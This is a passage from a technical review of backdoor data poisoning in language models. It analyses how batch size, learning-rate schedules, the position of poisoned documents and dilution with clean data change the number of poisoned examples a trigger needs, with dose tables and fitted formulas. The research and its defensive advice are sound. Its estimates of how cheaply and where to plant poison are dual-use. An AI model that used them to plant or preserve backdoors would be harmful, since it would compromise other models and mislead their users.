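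Dense poisoning can also weaken a backdoor by leaving too little clean text, regardless of the number of updates. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 30,000 examples showed the backdoor in 58.7% of triggered responses when 30% of the examples were poisoned, but in none when all of them were. Each extra poisoned sequence in the Pythia experiment also replaced a clean one, so the loss of clean text may explain some of the density effect.

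### Batch size and learning rate

A scattered poisoned document is usually alone in its batch whatever the batch size, but it makes up a smaller share of the averaged gradient in a larger batch. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) tested batch sizes from 1 to 32 when fine-tuning models that describe computer code. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, average ASR fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at 32. The study attributes this to larger batches giving fewer poisoned updates, each diluted by clean examples. But at that poisoning rate, a poisoned example in a batch of 32 shares the batch with an average of only 0.03 other poisoned examples, so the number of poisoned updates hardly changes. Almost all of the drop must come from dilution and from the smaller total number of updates, which moves the weights less over the run unless the learning rate rises to compensate.

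*TRAP* (2026), a study of how models memorise private data, found a similar dilution effect. A single pass with a separate update for each medical case produced as much memorisation as seventy epochs in batches of sixteen at the same learning rate. For long essays with only a few sensitive tokens, several epochs of ordinary batches produced more memorisation than a single pass of one-essay updates. Concentrating an update on one document therefore helps less when only a small part of that document contains what the model is meant to learn.

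These comparisons don't show whether batch size itself matters, because its effect depends on the learning rate. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) separated the two effects for rarely seen associations. Its models learn which web page a search query should lead to, and in this experiment they trained on each query–page pair exactly twice, with 32 million pages in all. The researchers kept the examples and their order the same, varied the batch size from half to four times the baseline, and either kept the learning rate fixed or scaled it in proportion to batch size.

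Larger batches ended with worse recall when the learning rate stayed the same, but better recall when it was scaled with the batch size. With scaling, a 600-million-parameter model ranked the right page first for 20.5% of trained queries at the original batch size and 22.9% at four times that size. A 4-billion-parameter model went from 37.9% to 43.5% when the batch size doubled. Forgetting did not depend on batch size when measured against the learning rate summed over the updates that followed.

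The optimiser's rescaling would produce this pattern. In a batch four times as large, one example's share of the gradient falls to a quarter, but the random variation from the other examples falls only to a half. After rescaling, the example's effect on the update therefore halves if the learning rate stays the same and doubles if the learning rate quadruples. A scattered poisoned document should respond in the same way, although *Octen-WebGR* did not study backdoors.

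Pretraining results differ on the effect of batch size, and the learning rate may be part of the reason. Chang and colleagues saw larger gains per exposure in smaller batches. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) instead found that larger batches increased verbatim memorisation, most of all for sequences seen more than 32 times. Its 1-billion-parameter models trained on a constant number of tokens in batches of 0.5 to 2 million tokens. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) repeated a test of injected text in Pythia at batch sizes of 32 and 1,024 sequences, with the same number of injected sequences in each batch. The results ranked the same at both sizes, but the paper treats absolute values as comparable only within one batch size. A required dose measured in small batches on a resumed checkpoint may therefore not carry over to a full-scale run.

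Adjusting batch size might also help defend against backdoors. *Mithridates* (2023) searched for training settings that make image classifiers harder to backdoor. On CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, batch size, learning rate, momentum and the choice of optimiser all affected resistance. On the more complex tasks, the best settings raised the share of data an attacker had to poison by a factor of 2.5 to 5, with some loss of accuracy. The search changed all the settings together, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from batch size.

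## Poisoned documents early, late or throughout training

The position of a poisoned document in a training run could matter because earlier clean training might make the model harder to poison, and later clean training gives the model time to forget the poison. The 72-model experiment mixes these two effects because it scattered the documents at random, so every model trained on some of them early and some late.

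The toy model described earlier includes only forgetting, so in it poison always has a stronger effect if it arrives later. The table shows the model's predictions for a run of 10,000 updates when all the poisoned documents are evenly spaced within one part of the run.

| Part of the run that contains the poison | Poisoned documents needed in the toy model |
| --- | --- |
| First quarter | 216 |
| Second quarter | 158 |
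| Third quarter | 112 |
| Last quarter | 63 |
| Whole run | 112 |

These numbers depend on the assumption that clean training beforehand makes no difference. A pretraining experiment supports that assumption, but a fine-tuning experiment contradicts it.

### Poisoning one model at three stages of pretraining

Souly and colleagues tested whether a model is harder to poison after it has trained on more clean text. They took three checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 updates, when it had trained on about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens. They then trained each checkpoint on ten batches containing only poisoned sequences, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They used the same constant learning rate for all three, the lowest in Pythia's original schedule, so that differences in step size would not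 obscure the effect of the earlier training.

All three checkpoints reached a high attack success rate (ASR) after four poisoned batches. Four times as much clean pretraining did not make the model noticeably harder to poison. This agrees with what Chang and colleagues found for invented facts.

Souly and colleagues also searched by computer for a simple formula that would fit their Pythia results, and found

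ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

where β is the amount of poison. The formula makes sense only if β counts fully poisoned batches, since otherwise it would predict a working backdoor after four poisoned sequences. Read that way, it gives an ASR of 14% after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four. The amount of clean data does not appear in it at all. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit equally well over the range they tested, so the exact shape of the curve means little.

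The experiment could have missed a small effect. Each batch held 1,024 sequences, so the four batches contained about 4,100 poisoned sequences, over sixteen times the 250 documents that were enough in full pretraining runs. If the latest checkpoint had needed 10 or 20% more poison than the earliest, its curve would have shifted by less than one batch, and three random seeds might not have revealed the difference. The earliest checkpoint was a quarter of the way through pretraining, so the experiment did not test poisoning before that point.

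Poisoning left clean accuracy unchanged but lowered near-trigger accuracy (NTA) somewhat. When the researchers continued with clean pretraining, NTA soon returned to nearly 100%, while the attack success rate fell only slowly. They point out that this makes a backdoor from earlier in the run harder to detect. A developer who tests models with unusual phrases, hoping that one resembles an unknown trigger, would therefore have the best chance of finding a backdoor soon after the model learns it. This is a reason to test checkpoints saved during the run as well as the finished model.

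### Poison at the start, at the end or shuffled in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues directly compared where poisoned examples appear in training by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They trained for a single pass over datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, with a constant learning rate of 0.00005. For each poisoned example, they added a harmful request without the trigger, which the model was trained to refuse. The rest of the dataset was harmless instructions. They either shuffled all the examples together or put the poisoned examples and the refusals in one block at the start or end.

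Poisoned examples worked best when shuffled through the training data, at both dataset sizes. Placing them at the end of training worked about as well with 100 examples, but not with 20.

The researchers describe poison at the start in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In their discussion, they say 20 poisoned examples were enough at the start but not at the end. In their summary of the same comparison, they call poison at the start "mostly ineffective". Both could be true if 20 early examples leave a weak backdoor that survives the remaining fine-tuning, and adding more early examples strengthens it very little. They also found that much longer clean fine-tuning, on about 100,000 examples, reduced the ASR of early poison to nearly zero regardless of the number of poisoned examples.

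The failure of 20 late examples contradicts the toy model. A dataset of 10,000 examples fills about 312 batches of 32. In a run of that length, a backdoor in the toy model needs 47 poisoned documents if they come at the start, 38 if they are spread evenly and 20 if they come at the end. Late poison always works best in the toy model because it has no time to fade. In this experiment, it worked less well than early poison when there were few poisoned examples.

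Souly and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that the result depends on the order of the training data as well as its content. They reason that the harmless fine-tuning must make the backdoor harder to learn, because it is the only difference between the start and end of the run. A second result supports this. When they used 1,000 examples instead of 10,000, so that less harmless fine-tuning came first, late poisoning succeeded with fewer poisoned examples. They "do not have a good explanation", but guess that the harmless fine-tuning moves the weights to a point from which the poisoned behaviour is harder to learn.

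The optimiser's state also changes during a run, so the harmless fine-tuning may not be the only difference. Twenty poisoned examples and their twenty refusals fill little more than one batch. If the optimiser used momentum in the usual way, poison in the last batch or two would have only a small part of its effect before training stopped. This delay could explain part of the failure at the end. It doesn't explain why late poison did better in the smaller dataset, because the delay is the same after 30 clean updates as after 310, so some of the resistance probably has another cause.

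Chance may also have played a part. Souly and colleagues fitted another formula to their shuffled runs with this model, and for a dataset of 10,000 it gives an ASR of about 11% with 10 poisoned examples, 55% with 20 and 84% with 40. Twenty examples are on the steepest part of the curve, where a small disadvantage can make the attack fail. The researchers took the median of five runs, but other experiments near the required dose have shown large differences between seeds. They also tested fewer doses with the poison at the start or end of training than with it shuffled, so the number that late poison needs could be anywhere between 20 and 100.

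### Why shuffled poison works best

Comparing shuffled poison with the two blocks tests the effect of grouping as well as position, because shuffling spreads the poisoned examples over many more updates, as the table shows for batches of 32.

| Poisoned examples | Poisoned updates, in one block | Poisoned updates, shuffled among 1,000 | Poisoned updates, shuffled among 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
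| 20 | 2 | about 15 | about 19 |
| 100 | 7 | about 31 | about 86 |

Spreading poisoned examples throughout training should strengthen their effect, because successive updates can build on each other in a way that examples in the same batch cannot. Some of the examples also arrive late enough to escape most of the forgetting. An experiment to separate these effects would have to put each poisoned example in its own batch in every arrangement, so that only the position changes.

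*Homeopathic Learning* found that clean examples of the same kind, without the trigger, can strengthen a backdoor, apparently because the model learns from the contrast which feature of the prompt matters. This effect probably explains little here, because the refusals, which provide the most direct contrast, stayed beside the poison in all three arrangements.

No single correction for position would make the toy model fit these results, because poisoning at the end was clearly more effective than poisoning at the start with 100 examples but less effective with 20. The two positions seem to have differently shaped dose curves. Early poison may stop adding much once the model reliably gives the poisoned answer, because small remaining errors produce small gradients, and later training may then remove much of what the model learned. Late poison may need a minimum amount before it has any visible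 effect. Together, these effects would produce the crossover, but Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The pretraining and fine-tuning results differ on whether earlier clean training protects a model, but they may not conflict. The Pythia checkpoints received thousands of poisoned sequences, and the fine-tuned models also showed little resistance at 100 poisoned examples. If clean training protects a model only when the number of poisoned examples is near the minimum needed, the Pythia test would have missed the effect. Pythia also saw more of the same mixture of text between 35,000 and 142,000 updates, whereas the harmless fine-tuning moved Llama onto a new and much narrower dataset. Repeating the checkpoint experiment with a few dozen scattered poisoned documents would show which difference matters.

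All of these fine-tuning experiments used a constant learning rate. Poisoned documents that appear late in training become much less effective when the rate falls towards zero, as it does in most training runs.

### Text inserted into one part of a pretraining run

The best evidence about the effect of a document's position over a whole pretraining run comes from harmless text. *Hubble* is a set of open models built to study memorisation. Its researchers inserted book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions into the training data, each between 1 and 256 times, and left other texts out entirely for comparison. The insertions made up 0.08% of the 100 billion tokens in the smaller training set.

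For six of the models, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, the researchers inserted the text in only one part of the training run. Two models had it in the first or second half, and four had it in one of the quarters. The researchers compared these six with a model that had the same text spread over the whole run and with one that had none.

The final model had not memorised text that appeared only in the first quarter of training. Text that appeared only in the last quarter was easier to extract than the same text spread over the whole run. The toy model predicts this order, with the last quarter strongest, then the whole run, then the first quarter.

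The researchers also tested saved checkpoints every 2,000 updates, using texts with 256 copies. They measured the likelihood of Wikipedia passages and how often the model preferred a news sentence it had trained on to a paraphrase. In all four quarter runs, both measures rose while the copies were arriving, peaked when the last copy had passed, and then fell. So at least for the first quarter, the model had learned the text and later lost it.

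Restricting the text to one quarter of the run also put the copies closer together. The run lasted about 48,000 updates, so 256 copies were about 188 updates apart on average when spread throughout, but only 47 apart within one quarter. When copies are closer, less of each gain fades before the next one arrives. This helps to explain the high peaks but cannot explain why early text was lost.

The learning rate is a more serious complication. It fell smoothly from a peak of 0.0004 to 0.00004, and was about a quarter of its peak or less during the last quarter of training. Each late exposure therefore moved the weights less, but the clean training that followed also erased less. Early exposures caused larger updates and were followed by a long period of training at high rates. The *Hubble* runs all used the same schedule, so they show the combined effect of position and learning rate. Separating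 the two would require a run with a constant rate.

This may also explain the disagreement with Banaei and colleagues, who found that early and late insertions were remembered about equally well. Their run covered a phase in which the learning rate fell towards zero, whereas the rate in *Hubble* was still a tenth of its peak at the end. If the last exposures barely change the weights, their recency does little to help the model remember them.

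The loss of early text in the *Hubble* run is evidence against a large permanent trace from each exposure in a 1-billion-parameter model. Such a trace would help explain the near-constant dose in the 72-model experiment. The first quarter of the *Hubble* run ended about 36,000 updates before training did, and the researchers found no memorisation of text from that quarter in the final model. This matches the toy model without a permanent trace, which forgets everything after about 22,000 updates. Any lasting trace was too small for the researchers' tests to detect. Larger models may differ, because earlier work found that they keep more.

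### Why recalling a text differs from obeying a trigger

A model might forget a passage but still respond to a trigger, or remember the passage but not respond to the trigger. As with invented facts, a passage can become more likely under the model without changing what the model writes. In an 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* model, 4 copies of a Wikipedia passage clearly raised its likelihood, but the model continued passages word for word measurably more often only from 16 copies.

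A backdoor also has to work in new situations, and memorised text does not always carry over to them. The researchers inserted questions from a reasoning test called WinoGrande into the training data, some as completed sentences and some as multiple-choice questions. The models did worse on the same questions in the other format than on questions they had never seen. In another run, a model trained on paraphrased questions from a general knowledge test still answered the originals no better than chance.

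Results differed for invented biographies. Given the rest of a biography, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases chose the right missing detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% for a model trained on exact copies. Given only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better, at least for biographies with many copies. Training on varied text weakened recall of the document but made the knowledge easier to use with a different prompt. Poisoned documents also vary in wording and have to teach something that works in new prompts, so they probably resemble the paraphrased biographies more than the exact copies. The *Hubble* runs that restricted text to one part of training used exact copies, so they do not show how position in training affects learning from varied text.

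Each memorised passage is a separate thing to learn, but all 250 poisoned documents teach the same link between a trigger and a behaviour. Their closest match is therefore a single passage with 256 copies. If backdoors faded as such passages do, poison confined to the first quarter of a similar run would leave little or no backdoor at the end.

Backdoors may fade more slowly than passages a model has learned. Clean text keeps training the model on the ordinary words and phrases that make up a passage, and each update can disturb what the model learned about it. A rare trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so clean training seldom changes the model's response to it directly. This protection is only partial, because the response depends on parts of the network that clean training uses all the time. The slow loss of ASR in the Pythia experiments does not show whether backdoors fade more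 slowly, because none of these experiments compared a passage and a backdoor in the same run.

### Putting less trusted data first

*Hubble* recommends placing sensitive data early in training and diluting it in a larger dataset. This advice is meant for copyrighted, private and test material, which a developer can often identify. A developer who could identify poisoned documents would remove them instead. Developers could still apply the advice to whole sources by training first on text that anyone can edit or publish, then on carefully checked text.

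The evidence mostly favours training on less trusted sources first and clean sources last. The effect of early text disappeared in pretraining, and early poison was mostly ineffective in fine-tuning. With 20 fine-tuning examples, however, early poison worked better than late poison. Any backdoor that survives from the early part of the run will also be harder to find. The method depends on the late sources being clean, and a developer who ends training on a popular public source would let outsiders poison the most sensitive part of the run.

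The full pretraining runs described so far can't show the benefit for backdoors because their poison was scattered. *Hubble*'s design would show it if the inserted texts were poisoned documents and the researchers measured ASR at the end.

A method from outside language modelling offers finer control. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026) studies backdoors in models trained on DNA sequences, and its training program places each poisoned sample at a chosen point in the run. One schedule spaces the samples evenly. The other makes them steadily more frequent, so that after a fraction f of the run the model has seen

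N × f²

of the N poisoned samples. With 250 samples, about 62 would fall in the first half of the run and 188 in the second, including 109 in the last quarter. In the toy model, for a run of 10,000 updates, the second schedule needs about 87 documents instead of 112.

The program records exactly how much poison the model has seen at each step, so researchers can measure the effect of many doses in a single run instead of training a new model for each one. In both schedules, however, the amount of poison grows as training continues, so a late rise in the backdoor's strength could come from the extra samples or from the stage of training. To separate the two, researchers would have to train models on the same number of poisoned documents at different stages, with the same spacing and learning rate, and measure the backdoor's strength right after the last poisoned document and again at the end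 of the run. The first measurement would show how easily the model learns the backdoor at each stage, and the second would show how much of it remains.

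## Learning rate and learning-rate decay

A backdoor needs more poisoned documents when the learning rate is lower. In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, cutting the rate sixteenfold raised the required number from 20 to 90. Developers usually lower the rate during pretraining, so poisoned documents near the end of a run affect the model less, but the model also forgets them more slowly.

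### The usual schedule

Most training runs begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs from zero to its peak, and then lower the rate for the rest of the run. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), which trains existing models further on newer text, the warm-up takes 500 updates and the rate then falls in a straight line to a tenth of the peak. Many pretraining runs follow a cosine curve instead:

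rate = lowest + (peak − lowest) × (1 + cos(π × f)) / 2

Here f is the fraction of the decay that is complete. If the lowest rate is a tenth of the peak, the model trains at 87% of the peak after a quarter of the decay, 55% at the halfway point and 23% after three quarters. Some developers hold the rate at its peak for most of the run and lower it only in a short final phase, a schedule called warmup-stable-decay.

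### Why the rate affects both learning and forgetting

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, derived an exact formula for how one update changes a model's loss, or prediction error, on any chosen text. It covers AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimiser that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The formula splits the update into one part for each sequence in the batch, one for momentum and one for the shrinking of the weights. Each part changes the loss by

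−(sensitivity of the text) × (size of that part of the update) × (alignment)

Sensitivity measures how strongly the loss on the text reacts to movement of the weights. Alignment is 1 if a part of the update moves the weights in the direction that lowers this loss fastest, 0 if it doesn't change the loss, and −1 if it raises the loss fastest. The learning rate multiplies the size of every part of the update. Halving it therefore roughly halves both how much the model learns from a poisoned document and how much each later clean document weakens the backdoor.

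How much of a backdoor clean training erases depends on alignment, which differs between texts. Eichin and colleagues measured alignment in Pythia models by simulating single updates at saved checkpoints. For memorised texts that occurred more than five times in the training data, updates on other data had negative alignment, so ordinary training kept erasing them. For memorised texts that occurred five times or fewer, alignment was close to zero. If a backdoor resembles these rarer texts, clean training barely weakens it, so learning-rate decay would do little to preserve it but would still weaken any poison that arrives late. These measurements are limited because the researchers left out momentum, estimated the optimiser's rescaling and studied only 32 texts of each kind.

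### Required dose at different constant rates

The clearest measurements of how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs come from GPT-3.5-turbo. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, some of them poisoned to make it answer in German after a trigger. They tested 0 to 180 poisoned examples in steps of ten, again with one example per batch, and varied the learning-rate multiplier in OpenAI's fine-tuning service between 1 and 16. The attack took 20 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate at a multiplier of 16, and 90 at a multiplier of 1.

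The dose rose 4.5-fold when the rate fell 16-fold. If the relationship is a power law, its exponent is

−log(4.5) / log(16) ≈ −0.54

so the required dose is proportional to the learning rate to the power −0.54. Halving the rate would then raise the dose by about 46%, and cutting it to a tenth would raise it 3.5-fold.

This exponent comes from two endpoints in one setting, and many other curves would pass through them. Because the tests used steps of ten, the true threshold could be anywhere between 10 and 20 examples at the high rate and between 80 and 90 at the low one, which allows exponents from about −0.5 to −0.8. The main experiments on the same model used a multiplier of 2, where the power law predicts about 62 examples. That falls within the measured range of 50 to 90, but the range is too wide to test the curve. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method, so outsiders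 cannot convert the multipliers into actual learning rates.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same trend. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples at several constant learning rates, using the harmful-compliance backdoor from their other Llama runs. The attack reached a high ASR at a range of rates, but it needed more poisoned examples at lower ones. The trend therefore holds for two models and two behaviours, although only the GPT-3.5-turbo runs have a numerical estimate of its size.

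### Runs in which the rate fell

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama with a learning rate that decayed linearly from 0.00005. When they shuffled the poisoned examples through the data, the results were similar to those at a constant rate. The average rate over such a run is about half the starting rate. Under the power law from GPT-3.5-turbo, halving the rate would raise the number of poisoned examples needed by only about 50%, a difference that noise between runs could easily hide.

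Poisoned examples placed at the end of training largely failed to create a backdoor, even with 100 examples, a number that had worked well at a constant learning rate. The researchers attribute this to the small learning rate at the end. The 100 poisoned examples and their matching refusals filled the last 200 places in the data. If the rate fell to zero, the model trained on these 200 examples at an average of 1% of the starting rate in a dataset of 10,000 examples, and 10% in a dataset of 1,000.

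Poisoned documents at the start of training were also mostly ineffective, although they were trained on at the highest learning rates of the run. The clean training that followed moved the weights less than it would have at a constant learning rate, but the reduction was too small to preserve the backdoor.

The Pythia checkpoints gave a different result. The earlier comparison used one low learning rate for all three checkpoints, and Souly and colleagues repeated it with each checkpoint's rate from the original run. The model still reached a high ASR after roughly the same number of fully poisoned batches, though the results at update 35,000, where the rate was highest, were noisier. If the rate followed a cosine curve ending at a tenth of the peak, it would be almost nine times as high at update 35,000 as at update 142,000, and the power law would predict about a threefold difference in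 dose.

The experiment may have been too coarse to detect such a difference, since it could count doses only in whole batches of about a thousand poisoned sequences. Large steps computed entirely from poisoned text might also overshoot, which would explain the noise and cancel some of the advantage of a high learning rate. The test does show that the learning rate can have a small effect when the poison is very dense, but it did not include the more realistic case of scattered documents.

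### Whether decay helps or hurts late poison

The toy model from earlier sections can show why the net effect is hard to predict. Suppose a run lasts 10,000 updates and the learning rate falls linearly from its peak to a tenth of that value. A backdoor still needs 20 units of learning at the end. Forgetting follows the same logarithmic curve as before, but it now depends on the learning rate summed over all later updates, as in *Octen-WebGR*, instead of on the number of those updates.

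It remains uncertain how much less a model learns from a document at a lower learning rate. The table compares two assumptions about this, for a case where all the poisoned documents arrive at one point in the run. The constant rate in the third column equals the peak learning rate.

| Point in the run | Rate (share of peak) | Documents needed, constant rate | Documents needed, falling rate, gain proportional to the rate | Documents needed, falling rate, gain proportional to its square root |
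| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 100% | 253 | 144 | 144 |
| One quarter | 78% | 186 | 136 | 119 |
| Halfway | 55% | 135 | 140 | 103 |
| Three quarters | 33% | 92 | 165 | 94 |
| Nine tenths | 19% | 65 | 210 | 91 |
| End | 10% | 20 | 200 | 63 |

Learning-rate decay makes early poison more effective, because later updates erase less of it, and makes poison at the end of the run three to ten times less effective. Both effects hold whether the gain from poison is proportional to the learning rate or to its square root. If the gain is proportional to the rate, position hardly matters until late in the run, when poison becomes less effective. If it is proportional to the square root of the rate, later poison is always more effective than earlier poison.

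The GPT-3.5-turbo measurement does not settle which assumption is closer. In the toy model, with poison spread evenly over 1,000 updates and the highest multiplier taken as the full rate, a 16-fold cut in the learning rate raises the dose 9.6-fold if the gain is proportional to the rate and 2.4-fold if it follows the square root. The measured increase was 4.5-fold, between the two predictions.

A direct measurement would compare two runs that are identical except for the poison in one update. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) similarly measures the change in a model's final loss when one data point is left out of a single update and the rest of the run stays the same. The same text can have a different influence at different stages of training. Making this comparison for poisoned documents, with ASR in place of loss, would combine the weaker learning and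 the slower forgetting in one number.

### How much models keep from the end of a run

For ordinary text, the low learning rate at the end of training does not seem to cancel the advantage of having been seen recently. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how much the likelihood of a text rose after the model had trained on it, then subtracted the rise over the same period for texts it had never seen, to remove the general improvement from further training.

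When tested immediately after training on a text, the models had memorised it more strongly early in the run than later, and this decline followed the cosine learning-rate schedule. By the end of the first pass through the data, however, the most recent texts were the best memorised, and many earlier ones had left no statistically detectable trace. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a higher learning rate makes a model store new information more strongly but also overwrite more old information. They did not test this by changing the schedule. The first pass ended at update 95,000 of 143,000, so their main results do not cover the last third of the schedule, when the rate was lowest.

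*LMEnt* (2025), which presents a set of small models trained on Wikipedia, provides more evidence that a low learning rate does not prevent late learning. It tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 updates on facts the model had just trained on. The share of facts the model newly answered correctly was highest in the final interval, even though the learning rate was lowest then.

A single exposure did not necessarily teach more at a low rate. Many facts appeared repeatedly, and the last exposures may only have completed what earlier ones began. Smaller steps also add less random variation to the weights, which could allow a partly learned fact to show in the model's answers. Similarly, ending a run with decay might reveal a partly learned backdoor that was too weak to measure earlier.

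A model's ability to encode text changes during a run, along with the learning rate. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, cites work in which models absorbed text most readily 10 to 20% of the way through training. By then the model has learned enough about language to encode a passage, and the learning rate is normally near its peak. The paper also cites a sharp rise in memorisation at the end of training, which fits with models remembering recently seen text better.

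### Decay and later fine-tuning

Decay during pretraining may also affect how well a backdoor survives fine-tuning. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, link the two through sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss curves around the model's current weights. In a sharper model, the same change in the weights alters the predictions more. When a network trains by plain gradient descent, its sharpness tends to rise to about

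2 / learning rate

and then hover there. Lowering the rate raises this limit, so the model can become sharper.

Language-model training uses more complicated optimisers, so Rofin and colleagues tested the idea on saved checkpoints. They measured sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and recording how much the predictions changed. In two models trained with warmup-stable-decay, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose rapidly when the rate fell. When they fine-tuned SmolLM3 from different checkpoints, it lost more of its general abilities if fine-tuning began after the decay. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

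If backdoors behave like general abilities, fine-tuning would weaken a backdoor learned before the decay more than the slow forgetting during the decay suggests. Sharper models may also learn new behaviour more readily, which would make poison in the fine-tuning data more effective. This partly conflicts with Kim and colleagues, who found that late checkpoints acquired new knowledge less well. Neither study included a backdoor.

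Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at several learning rates and found that, at the same training loss, models trained at lower rates kept more of their original abilities. They recommend the smallest fine-tuning rate that does not hurt performance on the new task, but a low rate would probably preserve a backdoor too.

*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) tested whether backdoors planted in BERT, a 2018 language model that developers fine-tuned to classify text, survived fine-tuning at different learning rates. All of them survived at a rate of 0.00002. They began to fade at 0.00005, the top of the normal range, and two of them worked less than half the time at 0.00007. However, the backdoor the paper introduced lasted until the rate was so high that the model could no longer learn its task properly. A higher fine-tuning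 rate can therefore weaken some backdoors, but it isn't a reliable way to remove them.

Some developers may stop using decay altogether. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept the rate constant after warm-up in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. These models performed better after fine-tuning than models trained with decay, even where decay gave better results at the end of pretraining. A constant rate would let the model train on the last poisoned documents at the full learning rate. In the toy model, the number of poisoned documents needed at the very end would fall from 63 or 200 to 20, although any later training at a high rate would erase the backdoor faster.

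## Clean data mixed in among the poisoned documents

Most experiments on backdoors found that adding clean text to a training set hardly raises the number of poisoned documents needed. Clean text puts more updates between one poisoned document and the next, so the number should rise if a model loses part of the backdoor during each gap. In one group of fine-tuning experiments, extra clean data even turned poison with almost no visible effect into a working backdoor. Models do, however, memorise inserted passages less well in a larger corpus.

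A larger dataset also means more clean training after the last poisoned document, but if the poisoned documents are scattered at random, this stretch is a small share of the run. With 250 poisoned documents, it averages 1/251 of the run.

### Half and double the usual data in pretraining

In the main comparison of the 72-model experiment, the larger models learned more from each exposure, which could have hidden the effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues avoided this problem in the runs where they halved or doubled the data but kept the model size fixed. Their 600-million-parameter model trained on about 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, and their 2-billion-parameter model on about 20, 40 or 80 billion. With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest run had one for every 24 million tokens and the largest had one for every 320 million.

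The backdoor worked at every dataset size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. The number needed therefore grew by a factor of at most 2.5 between half and double the usual amount of data. This rules out the possibility that a model needs a fixed percentage of poison, which would have required a fourfold increase.

A smaller rise could have gone unnoticed. Suppose each batch held 2.1 million tokens, as in Pythia. The three 600-million-parameter runs then lasted about 2,900, 5,700 and 11,400 updates, and in the toy model from earlier sections the backdoor needs 66, 85 and 121 evenly spread documents. If the real number also grew by 84%, say from 120 to 220, 100 documents would still always fail and 250 would still always work. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the toy model predicts a threefold rise, from 109 to 347, which is too large to fit between 100 and 250. So the result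 counts against complete forgetting, provided the guess about batch size is roughly right.

How attack success changes during training is a finer test than whether the attack works at the end. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors emerged after models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents, despite different amounts of clean data. The agreement was closer in larger models.

A repeat of the comparison used the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, with 300 updates and between 0.1% and 5% of the sequences poisoned. The model sees 250 poisoned sequences within about 5 updates at the highest rate and about 244 at the lowest. The attack success rate (ASR) was still similar whenever the number of poisoned sequences was the same. The poisoning rates span a fiftyfold range, but the training was far shorter than a real run.

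### A hundredfold more clean data in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments varied the clean data much more, with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The Llama runs always used as many refusals as poisoned examples, so only the number of unrelated harmless instructions grew with the dataset. Attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

The GPT-3.5-turbo runs with the German backdoor used a different kind of clean data, English questions with English answers, which closely resembled the poisoned questions. The backdoor still needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes.

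This result is hard to reconcile with the toy model. Each update used one example, so the three datasets correspond to runs of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 updates. For runs of these lengths, the toy model predicts that a backdoor needs 49, 112 and 908 documents, or 49, 111 and 185 if every exposure leaves a permanent trace. The measured range allows less than a twofold rise. However, the toy model's forgetting rate comes from facts learned in pretraining, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service may use a learning rate at which models forget more slowly.

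The evidence is also most limited at the largest dataset size. Because of the cost, Souly and colleagues ran most doses at 100,000 examples only once, and doses of 40, 50 and 60 poisoned examples twice. Differences between seeds could hide a moderate rise in the dose a backdoor needs.

### The fitted equations

Souly and colleagues summarised these results with the same kind of computer search for a formula that they used for Pythia. For the Llama runs it produced

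ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Solving for β gives the dose for any chosen success rate:

β = ln( ln n / ln(0.86 / ASR) ) / ln(1 / 0.86)

For an ASR of 80%, ln(0.86 / 0.8) is 0.0723 and ln(1 / 0.86) is 0.151. With n = 1,000, ln n is 6.91, so the dose is ln(6.91 / 0.0723) / 0.151, or about 30. With n = 100,000, ln n is 11.51 and the dose is about 34. The attacker needs only three or four more examples for a dataset 100 times larger, because the dose depends on n only through ln(ln n).

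The effect of clean data looks larger at a fixed dose below the threshold, as the formula's predictions show.

| Poisoned examples | Predicted ASR, 1,000 examples in all | Predicted ASR, 100,000 examples in all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% |
| 60 | 86% | 86% |

Clean data appears to have no effect in tests with 60 poisoned examples but to cut the attack's success by almost two thirds in tests with 10, so testing only one of these numbers would give a misleading result.

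The formula for GPT-3.5-turbo is

ASR = (2 / n)^(0.9^β)

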